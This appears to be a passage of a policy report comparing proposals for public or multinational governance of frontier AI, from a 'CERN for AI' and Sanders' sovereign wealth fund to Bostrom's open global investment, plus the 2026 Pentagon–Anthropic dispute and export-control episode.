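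Hoos and Irgens would probably not consider this laboratory a CERN. Petropoulos and colleagues want both public and private funding, and would set up the laboratory under existing EU law to avoid waiting years for a treaty. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership, took that route and was running 10 months after the European Commission proposed it. Hoos and Irgens, who lead a network of European AI laboratories, want a treaty, public funding only, and independence from the Commission. They also want a single site where researchers from across Europe would work for a time, then take what they had learned home. Their article, which CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises, is about Europe's dependence on American technology and does not discuss what to do with a dangerous model.

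The Italian proposal is much cheaper. Giorgio Parisi, a physicist who won a Nobel Prize in 2021, presented a manifesto for a CERN for AI to Italy's Democratic Party, which now supports the idea. Stefania Bonaldi, who is responsible for the party's innovation policy, says in Il Riformista's *CERN per l’IA, Bonaldi* that it would cost an estimated €700 million to €1 billion a year at the start. The participating countries, which could include Britain and Switzerland, would pay. Bonaldi wants safety and ethics at the centre of the research. One year's budget would be several times the total that Canada and Germany have promised LawZero. Even the higher figure, though, is at most a tenth of what Petropoulos and colleagues think a frontier laboratory needs.

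### Merging the leading developers

Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, proposes a far more radical plan in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. He wants companies and countries to combine their most advanced work in one civilian project. They would first build chips and data centres secure enough to resist the most capable spies. They would then test one another's models, pool their safety research and agree on how much risk to accept. They would wait until after that to combine their computing power and methods, build AI well beyond human ability and distribute weaker versions around the world.

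The main benefit would be more time for testing. If the project were far ahead of everyone else, it could stop to run more tests without losing its lead to a developer that skipped them. The best safety researchers would also all work on the most important system, whereas each now helps only one company.

Brundage suggests starting small. One company might commit 1% of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then go to 3%. Or companies could sign a contract that takes effect only when enough of them have signed. Either method would reduce each company's risk of being the only one to make a sacrifice.

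To avoid concentrating power, the most important decisions would need approval from more of the participants, and randomly chosen members of the public might make some of them. Brundage notes that a member with a secret project of its own might vote for delays to catch up. The proposal leaves open which results the companies could sell, which is a large gap because companies that joined would still have investors who expected a return.

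At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every other company agreed to one. He said he thought so, and described a similar hope for an international equivalent of CERN, in which the best researchers would take the final steps towards human-level AI together, with advice from philosophers, economists and social scientists. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes the journalist Robert Wright's reply that this is easy to say when nobody expects the other companies to agree. Hassabis also said that a pause by one company or country would be no use without worldwide minimum standards.

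### An Airbus for AI

European governments created Airbus to compete with the American aircraft makers that dominated the market in the 1960s. In *Airbus for AI*, Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025) want countries such as Canada, Germany, Japan and Britain to create a Public AI Company in the same way. It would build frontier models and sell access to them, and a partner in each country would adapt, own and run a local version. A version of the idea in the *Taipei Times* (2025) would give the basic models away as public infrastructure.

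Tan and colleagues reject the CERN model because they think research consortia produce AI models that nobody uses. They want managers to respond to customers' needs rather than seek political favour. The project could start with ten people from two laboratories spending three months building a product from existing open models, using about $150,000 of computing. They suggest the Swiss team behind Apertus as a possible partner for a later launch. The proposal barely mentions safety. Public money would make the proposed company less dependent on investors, but it would still need customers and have to keep up with OpenAI.

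| Plan | Who would decide on release | What would stay secret | Effect on the number of frontier labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petropoulos and colleagues | Member states, with expert advice | Dangerous models' weights and sensitive research | One more, if it succeeds |
| Hoos and Irgens | Left open, though CERN's council has scientists and officials | Left open, though CERN publishes its results | One more, if it gets enough money |
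| Parisi and Bonaldi | Left open | Left open, but Bonaldi favours open models | Probably none at this budget |
| Brundage | Participants, perhaps with randomly chosen citizens | The best models' weights and perhaps some methods | Fewer |
| Tan and colleagues | Company managers and national partners | Left open | One more, if it succeeds |
| Hassabis | Left open | Left open | Fewer, for the final steps |

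### RAND's way of comparing the plans

RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) also finds that people use "CERN for AI" to mean different things. It identifies five concepts and proposes to assess the value of each with Porter's five forces, which companies use to judge whether an industry is worth entering. They consider the strength of existing rivals, how easily newcomers could enter, whether customers could use something else instead, and the bargaining power of suppliers and of customers.

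A new European frontier lab would probably do badly on this test. Its rivals are richer, customers can already download good models for free, and it would have to buy most of its chips from Nvidia. A laboratory that studied only safety would have few competitors. But its most important suppliers would be the companies whose models it wanted to examine, and the UK's AI Security Institute has found that this gives those companies a lot of power. Brundage's project would make its strongest rivals members, so nearly all the difficulty would be in getting them to join.

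The five forces tool has an important limitation for public projects, because it was made for businesses that need to earn money. A laboratory that prevented accidents would mostly benefit people who were neither its suppliers nor its customers, so it could be well worth paying for even if all five forces were unfavourable.

### Would another laboratory speed up the race?

In the simplest version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, with enmity at its maximum, adding a sixth team to the original five raises the chance of disaster from 80% to 83%, whereas merging the five into two lowers it to 50%. On these figures, merging existing labs would affect the risk much more than adding a public one.

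Petropoulos and colleagues reply that their laboratory would set an example by publishing safety assessments and protecting whistleblowers, and so encourage a race to the top. This might work if customers began to demand the same from every laboratory. But its systems would have to be good enough for customers to want them, which would also make the laboratory a stronger competitor.

A CERN for AI may never reach the frontier. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht considers middle-sized countries exceedingly unlikely to build frontier AI. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). Even rich companies have trouble keeping up, and Leicht notes in *The Moonshot* that xAI now rents computing capacity to Anthropic. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*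 is more hopeful, arguing that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others together have enough money and talent to keep real choices of their own, a more modest goal than reaching the frontier. A laboratory two years behind would hardly intensify the race, but it would also have little influence over how the leaders behave.

A serious attempt at a CERN for AI could damage relations between governments that now share intelligence as allies. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht expects that the United States would respond by imposing tariffs or blocking exports of Nvidia's chips. The other countries would then have to threaten to withhold supplies that American companies need, such as Dutch chipmaking machines.

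Brundage's plan has a different weakness, which is that China might see a merged Western project as an attempt to win the AI race. Brundage therefore wants the project to be public about its aims, and hopes that China will eventually join. If China stayed out, the project could slow down only as much as its lead over China allowed.

### Openness and security

If an AI laboratory admitted thousands of visitors, as CERN does, a spy could steal its model weights. Petropoulos and colleagues propose opening the lower-security programmes to outsiders and restricting the rest to trusted countries. As models improved, however, more of the work would move into the restricted programmes, and the laboratory would become less like CERN.

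Brundage answers that a project can protect its weights without hiding its existence, its rules or its decisions. Outside scientists could study the models on site or through a controlled connection, without taking a copy. This would give them more access to frontier models than most academics have today. But Brundage would also consider dividing technical secrets among different teams so that no single defector could take everything. He admits that this might make it too hard for outsiders to trust the project.

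CERN's ban on military work would also be hard to keep in an AI laboratory. Petropoulos and colleagues want theirs to strengthen Europe's cybersecurity, but attackers can also use a model that finds security flaws. Brundage is unsure whether to exclude military projects.

### The cost, and what the EU has paid for

The Centre for Future Generations' *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment* acknowledges that its €30–35 billion plan would take about a third of the seven-year budget of Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme. The plan would also take less than half of what Anthropic raised from its public share offering. The think tank's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* based the figure on what it would take to compete by 2026, including about 200,000 of Nvidia's best chips at the time, so it is probably too low by now. Chips last about four years, so members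 would soon have to pay for new ones. CERN's members commit for at least seven years, but they do not have to replace their main machine that often.

Governments have been reluctant to pay for frontier AI before. Tan and colleagues quote Sam Altman saying in 2021 that OpenAI had sought public funding before it turned to investors, but found no interest.

The EU has not founded a CERN for AI, although its leaders use the name. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced €20 billion for AI "gigafactories", large computing centres in several countries, as part of a €200 billion investment plan (Research Professional News, *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step*, 2025). Bonaldi still spoke of an Italian site as a candidate, so the €20 billion does not show how much the EU has spent. Smaller "AI factories" already support universities and start-ups,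 but the EU limited spending on computing to €400 million per factory. The think tank wanted 200,000 chips, and €400 million buys about 5,000 of them.

For research, the Commission has created RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. Hoos and Irgens describe the Commission's AI for Science effort as mostly a set of grant competitions. The Centre for Future Generations' *The RAISE trilemma* warns that without more focus RAISE could become "everything and nothing at once", and proposes a central laboratory with a network of programmes around it. The Commission's scientific advisers had recommended a distributed institute in 2024. Governments prefer a distributed institute because every country can then hope for a computer or a grant, whereas only one country can host a single laboratory. But scattered grants cannot pay for a frontier model, and no institution yet exists that could decide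 whether to release one.

### Should inspections come first?

*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the versions governments might accept would do little for safety, while those that would help most, such as pausing and merging all the AI companies, are unrealistic. The essay proposes starting with a treaty that bans the most dangerous kinds of AI, followed by an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The argument assumes that political will and enforcement are scarcer than research.

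History only partly supports this order. CERN's treaty came into force three years before governments founded the IAEA in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, so joint research evidently did not prevent later agreements on inspection. But CERN did nothing to limit nuclear weapons, so it is no evidence that a shared laboratory can replace a treaty.

Inspectors of AI would also need methods that nobody has yet perfected. Brundage stresses that sceptical outsiders must be able to verify that a system is safe without putting its secrets at risk. Petropoulos and colleagues include in their proposal research on tamper-resistant chips that could help show how their owners use them. A joint laboratory could work on such tools with a budget like Bonaldi's, without having to train a frontier model or compete for customers.

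*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes combining national rules, an inspectorate and a non-proliferation treaty with an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies to develop frontier AI. The partnership might make inspections harder to negotiate, though, because China would be asked to accept limits while its main rival continued developing frontier AI.

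Brundage accepts that any such agreement could fail as the Baruch Plan did. That American proposal of 1946 would have put atomic energy under the control of an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected it. However, a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, so governments could restrict new computing power more easily than software. They would still need American and Chinese consent to inspect the two countries' existing data centres.

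## Public ownership in the United States: the proposals and the government's own conduct

Most of the leading labs are American, so public ownership in the United States would affect frontier models directly, whereas a European laboratory would first have to build some. In 2026 American writers and politicians mainly proposed that the government take over labs, hold shares in them, or develop its own models alongside them. That year the government also blacklisted Anthropic and forced two of the company's models off the market, which gives some idea of how it might behave as an owner.

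### Turning failed companies into national laboratories

Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, want the government to take over the two companies if investors lose faith in them. (Senator Bernie Sanders has a different plan.) They would split each company in two. A national laboratory under congressional oversight would develop the models, and local or regional bodies would run the data centres like water or electricity utilities, with strictly regulated prices.

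Two public laboratories would have no investors to satisfy and no need to duplicate each other's training runs, so they could do more testing. But Google and other companies would still compete with them. Researchers would get civil service pay, and Schneier and Sanders accept that dissatisfied researchers would leave. A private lab that hired them could overtake the public ones.

The government would also step in only after a company had failed, even though a company close to bankruptcy already has little to lose from an accident. Anthropic looks unlikely to fail after its stock market listing. Schneier and Sanders also want the most important models to be open, but they don't discuss what a public laboratory should do with a model as dangerous as Claude Mythos.

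### Taking half the shares

In June 2026 Senator Sanders introduced a bill that would impose a one-time tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. According to its summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, any company with at least $200 million a year in AI sales would transfer half its equity to a public fund worth an estimated $7 trillion. A company with other businesses, such as Google, would have to separate them from its AI work. Leddy explains in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that the separated companies could not share directors.

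A seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party, and one seat would go to an expert on AI safety. The commission would have to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and solvency, but the summary does not rank these goals.

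Shareholders influence research only indirectly, by electing directors, who appoint the managers who decide which tests to run. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block a proposal at a shareholders' meeting but could not pass one alone. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Sanders also promised the government equal representation on each company's board. The seats would probably matter more than the stock at OpenAI and Anthropic, where special shares determine who appoints directors. With half the seats, the commission could hold up a launch that came before the board, but it could not order more safety research if the other directors refused. That may be enough for the senator, who wants the public to have "the ability to slow it down", according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

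The plan has a safety advantage that its supporters rarely mention. The fund would own half of every large American AI company, so it would have little reason to favour any one of them. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, such an owner has almost no enmity, and it could vote for all the companies to slow down together. But the other shareholders and the managers would still care who won, and slowing every competitor at once might conflict with the commission's duty to promote fair competition.

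The fund's annual payout would work against this. The bill promises to distribute 5% of the fund's value each year, or more than $1,000 per American at first. Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, points out that AI companies do not usually pay dividends, so the government would have to sell shares to raise money. If it sold 5% of its holding every year, its stake after n years would be

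50% × 0.95ⁿ

which is 47.5% after one year and about 30% after ten. The commission would lose its power to block shareholder votes alone after the first payment. It could avoid selling by pressing the companies to pay dividends, but then it would be demanding profits like any other investor. Voters would also notice the cost of caution. If a long safety delay reduced the companies' value by 10%, everyone's annual payment would fall by about $100.

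Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, oppose the plan mainly because they expect a government that owned half of the industry to relax rules and encourage sales. They think the large stakes that Norway's sovereign wealth fund holds in oil companies have made the government slower to act on climate change without making the companies greener. Their call for nationalisation in August is consistent with this objection. A national laboratory has no share price, so its owner gains nothing when its sales rise.

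Some of the industry's leaders like the idea of a public stake. Fortune (2026) reports that Sam Altman privately suggested one to officials well before the senator announced the bill. Sanders and Schneier suspect that AI billionaires expect to gain more from favourable policies than they give up in stock. President Trump has also shown interest, although the Associated Press reports that the senator's plan goes much further than anything Trump or Altman has suggested. According to Roll Call (2026), the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but Trump could still veto the bill.

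Avi-Yonah would prefer a *golden share*, a single share that gives the government special control rights. Britain used such shares to keep some power over privatised utilities, and the US government has one in US Steel. If the share carried no right to profits, it could give the government a veto over dangerous releases without giving it a reason to want more sales. Avi-Yonah thinks even this may not be enough, and that AI might need the close supervision that American governments once applied to railways and electricity companies.

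### A public developer beside the private ones

The third design leaves the companies alone. Federal or state institutions would develop and run their own models to compete with private ones. Sanders and Schneier call this a *public option*, a term from the US health insurance debate. *Policy 101*, a primer by Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir from Harvard's Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation, borrows a broader definition from a Vanderbilt University paper. That definition includes public data and computing, as well as utility-style regulation of the private industry.

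| Design | Safety tradeoffs | Release decisions | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| National laboratories | No investors, but private rivals remain | Public managers, under congressional oversight | Open models, with no stated exception for dangerous ones |
| Half the shares | The commission could block some decisions but not direct research | It could delay a launch that reached the board | The commission might learn more, but the summary promises the public no test results |
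| Public option | Private labs change only if customers or regulators make them | The public developer controls only its own models | The public model sets a standard for others |

A public option would push companies to improve on things customers can compare, such as price, privacy and the use of copyrighted text, but it would do much less to prevent rare disasters. The Swiss model Apertus, which Sanders and Schneier admire, has not visibly changed how OpenAI tests its models. The most useful part of the Allen Lab's proposal may be its plan to recruit technical experts into government. These experts could help officials check the companies' models even if the public model never caught up with them.

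### The case against a state owner

Somin (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, argues that the bill violates the US constitution. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property without fair compensation, and Somin thinks seizing half of a company is as clearly a taking of property as seizing half of a house. If the courts agreed, the government would have to pay about $7 trillion or give up the plan. Supporters can reply that the bill imposes a tax. Avi-Yonah cites the economist Dean Baker's argument that the 21% corporate tax already makes the government something like a partner in every company. But a tax on profits does not give the government votes in the company. Nationalising a failed company would be easier to defend, since the government could buy it for whatever it was worth. The public option would also be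 easier to defend, since it does not take anyone's property.

The political objection would remain even if the plan were lawful. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, expect trouble if the same government regulates AI companies, buys from them and owns them. A regulator might not enforce a rule that would reduce the value of the state's investment. A president might put political pressure on a company and justify it as protecting public money. A government that controlled chatbots could also influence what they tell people about the government, or get access to users' private conversations.

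The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest, but AI could make the consequences worse. A government that wants to do something illegal usually needs many soldiers and officials to carry it out, and some of them may refuse. Sufficiently capable AI could replace many of those people. Hart and colleagues wanted the armed forces to be publicly owned because a private owner could use them to extort the country. If that threat comes from the leader of the government, public ownership removes a possible obstacle.

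### Bostrom's alternative

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped to develop the race model, tries to avoid this danger by keeping the leading developers private. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more ordinary companies build human-level AI and let people and governments around the world buy shares in them. The host government would still regulate the companies and could forbid an unsafe release. A dangerous project would therefore need the consent of both the company and the government, whereas one in a state laboratory would need only the government's. Bostrom notes that Harry Truman, as vice-president, did not know about the Manhattan Project until Franklin Roosevelt died.

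Foreign shareholders are an important part of the plan. If China, for example, owned up to 20% of the leading American developer, it would profit from the company's success and have a little less reason to race against it. In the race model's terms, shared ownership lowers enmity. Bostrom doubts that this would currently be enough to make America's rivals give up their own projects.

Bostrom also argues that wide shareholding would be fairer than an American state project. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 if everyone has the same amount to almost 1 if one person has everything. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so if they owned a project equally and nobody else had a share, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates the figure for the world's existing shareholdings at 0.90 to 0.92, which is only slightly more equal, and his estimate is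 a rough guess. The comparison also equates money with votes, although an American with no savings would have a vote over a state project but no say as a shareholder.

Investors would need to trust the host government not to seize the company. To reassure them, Bostrom suggests treaties, public pledges and data centres in several countries. A more unusual proposal would give a group of countries digital keys, and the data centres would stop unless enough of those countries kept sending approval. Bostrom also expects rich and powerful shareholders to oppose confiscation.

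Those same shareholders would have a reason to oppose strict safety rules, which could also reduce the value of their investment. This extends Sanders and Schneier's objection to a public fund to everyone who owns the shares. The plan also leaves much of the race in place. Several companies would still compete, while a single company would be a very powerful monopoly that the government had helped to create. Founders and early investors who may have made AI more dangerous would be rewarded, though governments could tax some of their gains.

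Anthropic's stock market listing brought the industry a little closer to Bostrom's model. Many more people can now share in the company's profits, but its founders keep most of the control. After the events of 2026, investors can be less sure that the government will leave such a company alone.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

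Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. Current models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without human involvement. Surveillance law was also out of date, since the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

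The department held that elected leaders, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces operate within the law. At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave the company until 27 February to agree. If it refused, the department would either label it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions, treating it as essential.

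Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. The department then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court.

The first court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. The official justification for the government's three actions was a four-page memo written after two of them. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. The judge, Rita Lin, stressed that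 the department could choose another supplier.

In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse authorised military tasks, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It accepted that the company might have noble intentions but held that, under the law, Anthropic's conduct mattered rather than its motives. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that is open about its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers. The department can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and the work its contractors do for it, but the ruling does not ban Claude from the rest of the government.

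In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

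The dispute supports the argument for keeping labs out of state ownership. Anthropic could refuse because it had other customers and investors, and it could go to court because it had constitutional rights. A government laboratory would have had none of these, and its director would probably have had to obey or resign. But how well private ownership protected the public depended on Anthropic's principles. Other suppliers were willing to accept the department's terms, and Anthropic could not monitor how the armed forces used Claude or technically enforce its restrictions.

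### Export controls and a voluntary framework

In its next intervention, the government appeared more cautious than the company. On 12 June, three days after Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Leicht writes that officials were worried about cybersecurity at home and chose export controls because they were the strongest power available quickly. Allied countries also lost access, and Leicht thinks officials hardly considered them.

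The Commerce Department might have hesitated to do this if it had profited from Anthropic's sales, so the episode gives some support to people who want regulators to have no stake in the companies they regulate. It also shows that a government can stop a private lab's release within days without owning any of the lab.

An executive order in June also set out a framework for testing new models. Companies would give the government access up to 30 days before release. The order says that participation is voluntary and that it creates no licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government has in practice begun to license models. OpenAI, for example, limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Many safety researchers have asked for testing before release.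 But in November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell what a model has to do to pass or whether officials treat every company alike.

That uncertainty is worse for Anthropic than for most companies because it was suing the government when officials withdrew its models. Outsiders cannot check whether the lawsuit influenced the decision. Leicht attributes it to cybersecurity, and there is no evidence of retaliation. Published criteria would have protected the company from retaliation and the government from being suspected of it.

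### Which safeguards would help?

A regulator that owns no shares and runs no laboratory would address much of Huddleston and DeHaven's objection. Published test results would show whether officials had a safety reason for withholding a model. Legal limits on military use and surveillance would apply to both public and private laboratories, and no minister or chief executive could remove them alone. Fixed terms would protect directors who refuse a dangerous order, as long as the president could not dismiss them early.

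| Proposal | Independent regulator | Published tests | Limits on military use | Fixed terms for directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National laboratories (Schneier and Sanders) | Congressional oversight, and rules on computing charges | Promises openness but no specific tests | None | None |
| Half the shares (Senator Sanders) | An independent commission, but it is also the owner | None in the summary | None in the summary | None in the summary, which does limit each party's seats |
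| Public option (Allen Lab) | Utility-style regulation of private companies | None | None | None |
| Open global investment (Bostrom) | The host government regulates but need not own shares | Left open | Left open | Left open, but Bostrom wants stronger boards |

The senator's commission would be less independent than it appears. Leddy reports that each year the Commerce Secretary would adjust the computing threshold that determines which AI models count under the bill. A president who wanted to help a favoured developer could have the secretary raise it, though any company that sold enough computing or robotics would still owe the tax.

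The lack of limits on military use is the largest gap, because the government and Anthropic fought over those limits. Congress would probably not ban all military work at an American laboratory, as CERN's treaty does at CERN, but a narrower law might forbid the two uses that Anthropic refused. Congress could pass that law without buying any shares, and it would also bind the suppliers that accepted the Pentagon's terms.
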